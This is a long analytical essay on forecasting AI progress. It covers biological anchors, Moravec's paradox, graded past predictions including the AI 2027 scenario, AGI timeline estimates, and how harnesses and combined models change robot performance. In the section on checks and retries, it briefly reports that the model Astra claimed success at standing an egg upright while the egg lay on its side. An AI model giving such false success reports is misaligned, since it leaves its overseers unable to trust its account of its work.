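Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, had rejected the method soon after Cotra published it. He expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant, and expected AI to arrive earlier. Whether he was right about the new approach depends on whether the step-by-step reasoning that developers introduced in 2024 counts as one. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* says it does, while Alexander thinks the change was too small. Progress has so far been faster than Cotra expected, as Yudkowsky predicted.

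Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, defends a more modest use of the anchors in Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He argues that they can set limits on the date without fixing it. But *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* argues that the highest anchor isn't a true upper limit, because it leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world in which animals evolved. One estimate of that computation is negligible next to 10^41, and another is the 10^60 in the table above. The answer depends on how much of the world must be simulated for brains to evolve, which nobody knows.

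### Moravec's paradox

All these estimates are for human-level AI as a whole. A workshop owner would find it more useful to know whether machines will learn to diagnose a pump before they learn to tighten its bolts, which requires a ranking of tasks. Ranking them by how hard people find them is unreliable. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but didn't match people at marking every cat in a photograph until the 2010s.

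The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was comparatively easy to make a computer play checkers like an adult, but difficult or impossible to give it a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He attributed the difference to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them so good at it that it feels effortless. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and it feels hard because people are still bad at it.

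Erdil thinks the age of an ability is not enough to predict how soon machines will match it. Communication is also old, but an animal gains little from being good at it when the rest of its species is bad at it, so for most of that time there was little evolutionary pressure to improve. He suggests a rough measure of that pressure: the gap between an average person and the best people after the same amount of training. One mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another, but nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as anyone else's. A large gap suggests that evolution has left a lot of room for improvement and that machines will therefore catch up sooner. On this basis, he predicted in December 2024 that AI would automate much of mathematics, software and digital art before the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons.

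The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the paradox exists. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he points out that nobody has tested it, and that researchers mostly discuss tasks that only people find easy, such as playing football, and tasks that only machines find easy, such as searching the web. They seldom mention noughts and crosses, which is easy for both, or predicting hit songs, which is hard for both. In a set of 100 tasks, 25 of each kind, how hard a task is for people doesn't predict how hard it is for AI. But without the 50 that researchers seldom mention, every remaining task is easy for one and hard for the other.

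This objection is strong against the slogan but weaker against Erdil, who doesn't rank tasks by how hard people find them. But Narayanan also disputes the evolutionary explanation. Reasoning programs of the 1970s worked only in closed worlds with fixed rules, and he suspects that abstract reasoning isn't a separate skill that a machine could learn without the older abilities beneath it. He thinks the more important limits may be on feedback and knowledge. A chess program can play millions of games and learn immediately who won each one, but a program that writes legal arguments can't get quick, accurate verdicts on millions of them.

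AI's success in mathematics doesn't show whether a skill's evolutionary age or the ease of getting feedback matters more, because mathematics is both recent in evolutionary terms and easy to check. Ancient skills with plentiful feedback are a better test. Recognising objects is ancient, yet AI improved at it dramatically around 2012, once researchers combined old ideas about neural networks with graphics chips. Balance is ancient too, and robots learned it in simulation, where falling over does no damage. Both cases suggest that age matters less than whether a machine can easily get examples and practise. Age may still matter when data and feedback are scarce, because a learner then has to rely on the quality of its learning method, and evolution gave people a better one.

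### An expected order

A system can practise far more when its answers can be checked quickly. If a computer can check an answer in one second, a thousand copies of a model can get about 86 million results a day, whereas a thousand robots working around the clock get 24,000 if each attempt is an hour's repair on a real bench. Practice also requires some initial successes, so a score of exactly zero is a worse sign for future progress than a score of 1%. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* explains that step-by-step reasoning didn't seem to work before 2023 because a model that never gets close to the right answer produces nothing for training to reinforce.

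Combining data, feedback and evolutionary history gives a rough order. The ratings below are judgements, not measurements.

| Task | Examples to learn from | Checking an attempt | Evolutionary history | Expected order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing software | Very many | Often seconds | New | Early |
| Proving theorems | Fewer, but computers can make more | Seconds, if written formally | New | Early |
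| Diagnosing a pump from its sound and records | Some, mostly private | Hours or days | Mixed | Middle |
| Loading a dishwasher | Some video, plus simulation | A minute or two | Old | Middle |
| Running a company | Few | Years | New | Late |
| Feeling a thread begin to strip | Almost none | One ruined bolt each time | Old | Late |

The order of the rows can change when one of the columns changes. If a factory put touch sensors on its wrenches and recorded every bolt for a year, the last row would move up. Feedback can also become easier to get, because a model can grade another model's work, and judging a plan is often easier than coming up with one. 80,000 Hours adds that training on checkable problems seems to carry over to other areas at least a little, since OpenAI's first reasoning model got better at legal reasoning without any apparent training in it.

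Running a company is the best test of whether Moravec or Narayanan is right. Moravec's reasoning implies that it should be fairly easy for AI, because it is a recent skill that people are bad at, and Erdil did expect AI to take over substantial parts of senior management early. Narayanan's reasoning implies that it should stay hard for as long as results take years to come in. The evidence will favour Moravec if AI systems make good long-term business decisions before robots can load a dishwasher, and Narayanan if the order is reversed.

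### Possible, but when?

Birds had always shown that flight was possible, but nobody could have worked out from a bird that people would manage it in 1903. The brain is limited as evidence in the same way. Erdil's conditions show that a good enough learning method exists, and today's systems show that developers haven't found it, but neither shows how close they are. Experts' opinions don't establish this either. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions, and that the field has no resolved forecasts to check anyone's accuracy against.

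Measuring how quickly systems learn would help. Each year, testers could give the best robot a new chore and count the attempts it needs to succeed reliably, then do the same with people. If the robot's count falls from thousands to dozens while computing grows a hundredfold, that supports Erdil's assumption that more computing leads to better learning methods. If the count hardly changes, computing is a poor basis for predicting the date, and the even spread of probability has no justification.

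Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, raised a more specific objection in September 2025. He argued that the most significant advances would probably not come from larger language models, according to MIT SHASS's *What does the future hold for generative AI?*. He prefers *world models*, which learn as an infant does by watching and interacting with the world, and he thinks a robot with such a model could do a new task without being trained for it. He points out that a four-year-old has taken in as much data through the eyes as the largest language model has from text. That comparison is about raw quantity, and much of what an eye sees in one second repeats the second before. But it shows that text isn't the only large source of data, and text is probably not the best source for the bolt.

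In 2022 LeCun said that no text explained what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. 80,000 Hours reports that GPT-3.5 could answer the question with some consistency within months, and GPT-4 easily. But describing what will happen is much easier than controlling it with a hand, so the example is weak evidence about robots. LeCun's view would gain support if a system trained mainly on video and touch learned new physical jobs that the best language models could not learn with the same cameras, sensors and practice. If a language model learned to feel when a screw's thread is stripping after a few days with a touch sensor, that would be evidence against his view. Many systems now mix the two approaches, which will make it harder to tell who was right.

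80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and wants more people to work on the risks of AI, argues that engineering will overcome the known obstacles. Whenever one source of progress has begun to run out, researchers have found another, roughly every one or two years. This is partly because they can see when returns are falling and start looking elsewhere. They are already working on the most obvious weaknesses, such as difficulty learning from few examples. People also learn messy jobs within a few decades, so a machine should be able to learn them too.

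According to the same article, the strongest case against fast progress is that AI may become superhuman at well-defined tasks but stay poor at long, ill-defined ones, because those can't be checked quickly and aren't in the training data. It argues that AI is improving at those tasks too, from a lower starting point. It also predicts that computing and research staff will stop growing at their present rates soon after 2030. Under Erdil's assumptions, computing that triples every year gives about a 3% chance of success each year, but growth of 30% a year would give less than 1%. If the next few years of rapid growth don't produce the missing abilities, the wait could therefore be long.

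Loading a dishwasher would be a good test of the engineering view, since few people think it requires a new theory of intelligence. If better hands, touch sensors and more practice in simulation take robots from almost never succeeding to loading reliably within two or three years, known methods can probably overcome similar obstacles. If developers spend heavily on all of these and still fail, the robots are more likely to need a better way of learning.

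## How have earlier predictions about missing abilities turned out?

People have been predicting what computers would soon do, or would never do, since the 1950s, and we can now check some of those predictions. Some forecasters expected far too little and others far too much. Forecasters made both mistakes about driving in traffic within about ten years.

### Driving: first impossible, then imminent

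In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane wrote that a left turn against oncoming traffic involved so many factors that it was hard to imagine finding the rules a driver follows. Six years later Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, use this example to show how quickly such judgements go out of date, and then predict that truck driving "will soon be automated".

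Carmakers and technology companies predicted when self-driving cars would arrive. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In April 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, and by 2025 it operated in several American cities. Tesla's robotaxis began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car to monitor safety. Most trucks still had human drivers in late 2026.

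Levy and Murnane were proved wrong about the ability within six years. Brin's prediction was off by about three years for people in one part of Phoenix and by much more for everyone else. Part of the difference is that a demonstration requires far less reliability than a service. A car that handles 99.9% of difficult junctions would impress someone who rides in it for an afternoon, but at twenty such junctions a day it would fail about once every fifty days.

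### Rules about what machines can't do

Frey and Osborne thought that computers' abilities depended on whether a programmer could write rules to direct the machine "in each possible contingency". They therefore expected computers to do best on problems that could be specified and had a measure of success that was easy to check. Erdil uses this passage as an example of forecasters assuming that future AI will work like present AI.

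The first half of the rule failed. Language models can summarise a contract or explain a joke, though nobody wrote rules for either task. The second half has held up much better, since models still improve fastest where a computer can check their answers. Frey and Osborne also expected computers to spread to every non-routine task for which enough data became available, which is largely what happened with text. Their examples were less accurate. They said computers would soon take over truck driving but not persuasion, and in controlled experiments language models have since been at least as persuasive as people.

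Their best-known number, that about 47% of American employment was at risk, is harder to grade because it is an estimate of which jobs engineers could automate, not a forecast of how many would disappear. They said that they could not capture everything that affects whether employers automate a job.

Andrew Ng, who then led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, offered executives a simpler rule. In *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now*, Ng (2016) wrote that AI could probably take over, "either now or in the near future", any mental task that most people finish in under a second, such as spotting suspicious behaviour on security video or finding abusive posts. The rule has held up well for tasks like these. But Erdil points out that the table Ng used to illustrate what AI could do left out question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and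 mathematics. Most of these take people much longer than a second.

Ng wrote that a breakthrough on longer tasks might come but that there was no clear path to one, which was accurate in 2016. Readers who used the table to predict the next ten years would still have missed most of what happened.

In 2022, Yann LeCun made the bolder claim that even a "GPT-5000" would fail on his example of the pushed table, and this was refuted in less than a year. Claiming that something will never happen is risky because a single model can be enough to refute it.

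In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who had worked with language models for years, describes making the same mistake. From about 2018 to 2021, he thought the models were "fun toys to play around with" but had no practical use, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 did not change his mind. He was fairly certain that training a model to predict the next word could not produce more than a few coherent paragraphs. By 2025 he found such models extremely useful in his own work.

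Carlini's predictions were wrong despite his expertise, perhaps because he knew the weaknesses of current models so well. He now advises anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to write down in advance what a model would have to do to prove them wrong. He still suspects that some limit exists, but says he has no idea what it is.

### Dates that came and went

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do", but they still cannot do all of it.

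Carlini quotes an even bolder prediction, attributed to Marvin Minsky in the 1970s, that within three to eight years a machine would be able to "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke" and have a fight. Minsky later disputed the quotation. The machine it describes is close to an integrated system. Half a century later, language models can discuss Shakespeare and tell jokes, but nobody has shown one greasing an unfamiliar car.

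Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals are still training radiologists and competing to hire them. Software can read some kinds of scan as well as a specialist, but a radiologist also decides which scan a patient needs, compares it with older ones, talks to the other doctors and takes responsibility for mistakes. Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

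He misjudged both what software would be able to do and how that would affect the number of radiologists needed. If image reading took up 40% (an invented figure) of a radiologist's working day and software did all of it perfectly, a hospital with ten radiologists would still need six. If cheaper scans then led doctors to order 70% more of them, the hospital would need slightly more than ten.

### A forecast for 2030 at the halfway point

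In June 2023 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described the kind of language model he expected in 2030, which he called GPT2030. He thought people kept being surprised by AI because they looked at current systems and added whatever improvements felt reasonable. He instead measured the trend in each quantity and extended it, with adjustments. About half the time between his forecast and 2030 has now passed.

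| Steinhardt's forecast for 2030 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Superhuman at coding, hacking and mathematics | Early in mathematics and hacking, uneven in coding |
| Produces words five times as fast as people think | Reached |
| Enough computing for 1.8 million years of work at human speed | Probably reached, but hard to check |
| Copies pool what they learn, at 2,500 years of experience a day | Not reached |
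| Trained on unfamiliar data such as proteins and network traffic | Partly reached |
| Works for several human days before it needs help | Reached on tests, not in ordinary work |

Steinhardt expected a model to be better than most professional mathematicians at proving clearly stated theorems. At the time, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2028, and models reached that standard in July 2025. In November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He added that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Such a proof would go far beyond Steinhardt's forecast, though a human expert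 shared the work.

More than three years before 2030, OpenAI judged that Astra had crossed its Critical threshold for hacking. In *AI #197*, Zvi also describes a joint statement by American security agencies on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, and an appeal by the government and large technology companies to switch quickly to new forms of encryption. The details were still unclear when he wrote. The evidence on coding is more mixed. Models can finish a week's worth of programming on METR's tests, but OpenAI's agents still failed at most of the company's tasks in some kinds of software.

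**Speed.** Steinhardt put human thought at 380 words a minute, so five times that speed is 1,900 words a minute, or about 42 tokens a second. GPT-4 managed about 12 in 2023, and several leading models passed 42 in 2025. He also calculated that a developer could replace 125 copies of a model with one that runs 25 times as fast, which means each word takes five times as much computing. OpenAI now sells something similar, an expensive "Ultrafast" mode that Zvi's *AI #188* lists among the company's announcements. Words per minute can be a misleading measure, however, because current models often write thousands of words of hidden reasoning before they act. Claude moved Apple's robot arm much more slowly than a person would have.

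A company that has the computers to train a model can also use them to run many copies of it. Steinhardt estimated that the computing used to train GPT-3 could have run it for about 3,400 years at human speed, and that the figure for a 2030 model would be 1.8 million years, or about 480 trillion tokens. In October 2025 Google said that its products were processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, nearly three times as many. The comparison favors the prediction, because Google's total includes text that models read as well as text they write, and much of it comes from small models. Still, the quantity Steinhardt predicted for 2030 was already plausible in 2025.

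**Shared learning.** Steinhardt expected a million copies of a model to learn from their users at once and average the changes to their weights. Each copy would then gain 2,500 years of experience a day from all the others. The weights of leading models still stay fixed after release, so copies can share what they learn only through notes, which convey far less.

Models commonly handle new kinds of data, including pictures, sound and video, and some control robots. Training on proteins or astronomical images has mostly produced separate, specialised systems. Steinhardt was least confident about physical skill, giving a 40% chance that a general-purpose model in 2030 would be able to assemble a scale model of a Ferrari without help. That estimate still looks reasonable, because robots still struggle to load a dishwasher.

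His record so far is good, but "superhuman at various specific tasks" is a low bar, since a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic. He also mostly extended trends that already had scores above zero, where extrapolation works best, so we can learn little from his success about how to forecast an ability that has no scores at all.

### What happens when someone keeps score

Anyone can look back at a vague prediction and call it right. A fairer test asks many people for probabilities on the same questions and scores the answers afterwards. One common rule takes the difference between the probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and squares it:

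$$\text{penalty} = (p - \text{result})^2$$

A forecaster who gives a 2% chance to an event that happens gets a penalty of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for answering 50%, whatever the outcome.

In 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament. Some were experts on risks such as AI and pandemics, and others were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers, and the two groups had done about equally well on them overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. Their penalties under the rule above would be 0.95 and 0.84. Neither group did much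 better on MATH, a set of competition problems, where superforecasters gave 9.3% to the range that contained the actual score and experts gave 21.4%.

A later survey asked 421 people, most of them fairly new to AI work, to predict the end of 2025 about a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results:

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
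|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research (RE-Bench) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Hacking competitions (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer use (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
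| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasts were much better than those of 2022. The forecasters had a shorter period to predict, and while the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger model that raised the FrontierMath score to 24%. The forecasters were also a self-selected group that expected fast progress. Half of them thought that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

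The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, and Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of 2024 was around $6.4 billion. Even from that base, a forecaster who expected revenue to triple would have predicted $19 billion, but it grew almost fivefold. The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological, chemical and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high", which it did. That result is less clear than a test score because OpenAI sometimes raises a rating as a precaution.

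People who expected human-level machines before 2030 made one-year forecasts about as accurate as those of people who expected them later, so that accuracy doesn't show who is right about the longer term. Two people can agree that a model will score 80% on a test and disagree about whether that model can do anyone's job.

### Grading *AI 2027*

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research in 2027 and soon become far more capable than people. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland explains that the scenario's dates were close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when Kokotajlo began writing. Lifland adds that such a detailed story is unlikely to come true exactly, but gives people something definite to check.

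The AI Futures Project has checked its AI 2027 scenario by comparing the actual pace of events with the predicted pace. For example, the scenario has the leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, so on this measure events moved at about a third of the predicted pace. Across all the measures, the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the pace at about 65%. Revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. Progress in fixing software was far behind. The score on SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025 but reached only 74.5%.

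The total depends on choices the graders had to make. When they averaged the individual predictions instead of the categories, the pace rose to 75%, because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing, which was mostly on schedule. The figure for METR's time horizons was either 66% or 104%, depending on whether they compared reality with a graph they had published by mistake or the one they had meant to publish.

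By August 2026 the figure was 70% to 90%, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Some of the increase may have come from their dropping the old benchmark predictions from the list, including the poor result on software. They also acknowledge clear misses. In the scenario, China has combined its AI companies into a national project by mid-2026, and the public worries about AI far more than the surveys show.

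The group changed its mind again in November because of METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from this estimate that AI's contribution to research is five months ahead of the scenario. They published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, but doubt that any would change the main conclusion.

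Their own dates have moved a great deal. In early 2026, Lifland's median date for fully automating coding was in the early 2030s. By November, he expected AI to replace human AI researchers, a harder task, in 2027. It is sensible to change a forecast when new evidence arrives, but plans should not rely heavily on a date that moved by several years in ten months.

### When do people expect general AI now?

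Public forecasts for general AI differ by decades, partly because they are about different things. Several of these come from a table in *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard*, which warns that its definitions vary:

| Forecaster | What they are predicting | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can replace every human researcher at an AI company | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
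| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | AGI | About 50% by 2030 |
| Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters | AGI | About 28% by 2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The first general AI system | October 2032 |
| Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI | AGI | About ten years away |
| 2,778 AI researchers, surveyed in 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
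| The same researchers | Machines that could fully automate every occupation | 50% by 2116 |

The scorecard lists the researchers' date as 2040, but the survey's figure is 2047. The last two rows show most clearly how much wording matters. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two questions are nearly the same, yet the answers are 69 years apart. Some of the researchers evidently hadn't thought carefully about their answer to either question.

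The two Metaculus dates are easier to explain, because only the stronger version of the question requires a robot. To count as the first general AI system under that version, a machine has to assemble the model Ferrari from Steinhardt's forecast, pass written tests and get through a long conversation with suspicious judges. An integrated system is closer to the stronger version, while the AI Futures Project's milestone could be reached with robots no better than today's.

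Forecasts also differ in their assumptions about policy. The AI Futures Project now gives dates for a scenario in which developers go as fast as they technically can. Someone who expects governments to slow developers down could agree with the rest of the group's reasoning and still predict a later year.

People still disagree even about the same milestone, such as when AI will fully automate AI research, though two years should settle that disagreement. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of this happening in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people treat a possibility as the expected outcome. He would still be surprised if developers went at full speed and had nothing close to it by the end of 2028.

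### Are screens underrated and robots overrated?

Most forecasts made since about 2016, including those of Carlini, LeCun and the 2022 tournament, underrated what AI can do on a screen. There were exceptions in the other direction. Simon's forecast about chess was thirty years too early, and *AI 2027* expected too much progress in fixing software. These cases may also suggest that forecasters overrate AI's ability to do physical work and the speed of adoption. Forecasters who had recently watched scores rise quickly made smaller errors, some too optimistic and some too pessimistic.

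The evidence about physical work is mostly about cars, where the sceptics were wrong too. The results on adoption are mixed. Hinton expected a profession to disappear and it grew, but the survey's forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue by half. These results are compatible, because a hospital can spend a lot on software without dismissing anyone. Forecasts of adoption therefore need to treat sales and jobs separately.

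Famous failures are also a poor sample of past predictions. Writers repeat Simon's prediction because it is striking, but they rarely quote the many researchers who said in 1965 that such machines were a long way off. If 200 experts each make one prediction and 90% are right, writers still have 20 failures to cite.

A pattern found in a small sample can disappear in a larger one. In 1993 Pattie Maes of MIT listed colleagues who had predicted that people would one day copy their minds into computers. The predicted dates fell around the time each of them would turn seventy, early enough for them to do it before they died. It was a joke about wishful thinking, but some people called the pattern a law. When researchers later examined 95 dated predictions about AI, they found the dates scattered widely before and after the forecasters' expected deaths.

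Complete records are more informative. The State of AI Report, an annual review, ends with predictions for the next year and grades them in the following edition. State of AI Report's *Predictions* lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. The publishers grade their own predictions and advise readers to be suspicious of the partial hits. A 48% success rate could be excellent or poor, depending on how surprising the predictions were, and there is no way to tell without a probability for each one.

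Predictions about physical skills have been tested the least. None of the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey involved a robot, so nobody knows whether people who can predict a mathematics score to within a point would do better than chance at predicting how robots perform on the dishwasher task.

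## What changes when separate abilities are joined in one system?

Forecasters usually predict one ability at a time, such as solving mathematics problems or turning left through traffic. Even if every forecast were right, an integrated system could surprise them, because it may combine abilities to do things that no single ability would allow.

*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot, 2026) reports a clear case of a combined system outperforming both of its parts. In a simulated task from RoboDojo, a two-armed robot has to imitate a sorting sequence. Astra scored 0 out of 100 when it controlled the arms alone, and the robot model π0.5 scores 1.6 alone, according to published results. They scored 53 together when π0.5 proposed each series of movements and Astra either accepted the start of it or substituted a short correction. Each arrangement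 had only five attempts, but over ten tasks the pair also succeeded more often (48%) than Astra alone (26%) or π0.5 alone (about 16%). Astra changed only about one step in seven.

A much simpler way to combine models is to send each task to whichever one is best at it. This could help on RoboDojo, where Astra and the specialised robot models are good at different categories. Based on the scores in *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), a dispatcher that chose the best of the three top-ranked models for each category would average 37.6, compared with 29.0 for Astra. But a single model could still have achieved each success alone, whereas in Galbot's sorting task the two models had to work on the same movement.

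### One network or many services?

In 2022 DeepMind trained a single network, Gato, on 604 tasks. It could play Atari games, caption pictures, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm, all with the same weights. Gato turned words, images and movements into one stream of tokens and learned to predict what came next. It was more versatile than skilled, reaching at least half of an expert's score on about 450 of the tasks.

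Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI could become extremely capable without any all-purpose agent. Instead, many specialised services would each do a limited job, and some would develop new services.

In the pump workshop, a single network like Gato would process the mechanic's speech, recognise the blue pump and turn the wrench. Under Drexler's plan, a speech recogniser would pass her words to a planner, which would look up the last repair in a database and send an order to a robot controller. Engineers could replace one service without changing the others, and could read the messages between them. But a message can leave out something important, such as the sound of the pump rattling behind the mechanic if the speech recogniser passes on only her words.

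Dynin-Robotics, a robot model from Seoul National University, is a recent system in the style of Gato. As Ralls explains in *Picturing the outcome may help robots follow instructions*, it predicts the next movement, what the camera will see afterwards and what the finished scene should look like. Using the picture of the finished scene to steer the robot improved results only when the model also predicted the next camera image. Either addition alone made the robot perform worse than having neither, so researchers who tested them separately would have rejected both. On a real arm, the full system succeeded 78.4% of the time, slightly more often than π0.5, at 76.9%.

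Chen, Fang and Liu (2026), in *Can Astra Solve RoboMME without Breaking the Bank?*, built a system closer to Drexler's plan. RoboMME has 16 simulated tasks that depend on memory, such as finding an object after something has covered it. Astra chooses the next subtask, π0.5 carries it out in short bursts of movement, and a small vision model checks after each burst whether the subtask is finished. This system succeeded in 79% of attempts, compared with 18% for π0.5 alone. A similar system with an older planner, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in only 12%, so adding a bad planner can make a robot perform worse. The two systems also differ in their inputs and timing, so the planner may not explain the whole gap between them.

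Most robots controlled by language models resemble Drexler's services more than Gato, because a harness connects the language model to memory files, programs and a robot controller. The language model itself is a little like Gato, since one network reads text and interprets pictures. Unlike Drexler's services, these systems rely on one general model for most of the planning.

### Weak links and repairs

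Suppose the workshop assistant understands the mechanic 95% of the time, finds the right note 95% of the time and chooses the right repair 95% of the time, but turns the bolt properly only 20% of the time. It would complete about 17% of its jobs. Making the first three abilities perfect would raise this only to 20%, while raising the last one to 95% would raise it to 81%. Economists call a step that limits the whole process a *bottleneck*.

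An ability to notice and repair errors has the opposite effect. If a repair takes 50 steps and the robot gets each one right 98% of the time, it finishes the whole job only 36% of the time (0.98^50). Engineers could add a check that notices every failed step and has the robot try it once more. If the second attempt is independent of the first and just as likely to succeed, both will fail only 0.04% of the time:

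$$\left(1 - 0.02^2\right)^{50} \approx 98\%$$

The robot now finishes nearly every job, even though it is no better at any single movement. For a job of 200 steps, the same check raises the success rate from about 2% to 92%. A forecaster who had tracked only the accuracy of single steps would have had no warning of this improvement.

The calculation assumes a perfect check and a fresh chance on each retry. With 50 steps at 98%, weaker assumptions give these results:

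| Failures that the check notices | Retries that succeed | Whole jobs finished |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36% |
| Half | Half | 47% |
| Half | 98% | 60% |
| All | Half | 61% |
| 80% | 98% | 81% |
| All | 98% | 98% |

Retries are often not independent, because the cause of the first failure is still there. A robot that misjudges where a hole is will probably misjudge it again. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a small experiment in which Astra had to put blocks into a box. The full system succeeded with all four layouts, but with only two after researchers removed its record of past actions. In the other two, it picked up the block and then kept trying to put it down in the same way that had already failed. A retry helps much more if the system remembers what it has already tried, so adding memory to a robot can also improve its ability to recover from failures.

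METR's repeated runs suggest that retrying often doesn't help with software tasks either, since an AI usually got the same result each time it tried a task. Other errors make a second attempt impossible. The mechanic's assistant can pick up a dropped wrench, but it can't retry a bolt after stripping the thread.

The check can also be wrong. In one of Galbot's tests with robot hands, Astra was supposed to stand an egg upright but reported success while the egg lay on its side. If the same model acts and checks, one misreading of a picture can cause both the error and the failure to notice it. Chen and colleagues used a separate model for checking, but they did not measure how often it was wrong during the tests. When that model reports a subtask as finished before it is, the mistake enters the record that Astra uses to plan later steps.

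Feedback still helps. In the RoboColiseum tests, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80% without measurements of how far each movement had missed its target. The average time rose from 32.5 to 58 minutes because the robot needed about twice as many decisions to recover from its errors.

### One model, two harnesses

In November 2026, harnesses were compared by Robocurve, a start-up that publishes open-source software for testing robots, according to its page at the investor Y Combinator. The same model succeeded in 66% of 120 real trials with one harness and in 97% of 120 with another. A 31-point gap over that many trials is very unlikely to be due to luck.

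In Robocurve's smaller test with the three bottles, which Laurente-Ticong describes, the new control software let Astra adjust the arms' speed and send several commands without waiting for a reply from the model each time. Both versions of the software could call the model equally often. Astra succeeded in five of ten attempts with the old controls and all ten with the new ones, and the average cost of running the model fell from $164 to $13 an attempt.

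What the harness keeps between requests can matter just as much. On ARC-AGI-3's games, the standard harness lets Astra carry forward only the notes it writes, while a second harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the widest gap at the "low" reasoning setting, where Astra scores 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with the second. The second harness was also cheaper at every setting.

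Gains can also come from letting a model revise its work. *ρ Robotics Harness Optimization* reports on robot programs that the coding agent Codex wrote in one go and on programs that came out of an automated search for better versions. These are some of the largest recent gains that needed no change to a model's weights:

| Task | Before | After | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Astra at low effort | 17.5% | 98.0% | The harness kept the model's reasoning |
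| RoboDojo, Claude Opus 5.5 | 26.4% | 84.1% | The model practised and kept notes and code |
| Simulated robot arms, programs written by AI | 30% | 70% | A search tested and revised the programs |
| Standing up bottles, Astra | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 | The model could send several commands at once |

In a similar example from software development, *Harness-of-Harness* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises a study that put a coding agent inside a loop of planning, writing and independent checking. With the same model, the best relative improvement was 83%, which would raise a score of 35%, for example, to 64%. All these figures come from people who were trying to improve a score and had reason to publish when they succeeded, so they show how large a gain can be, not what to expect from a typical change.

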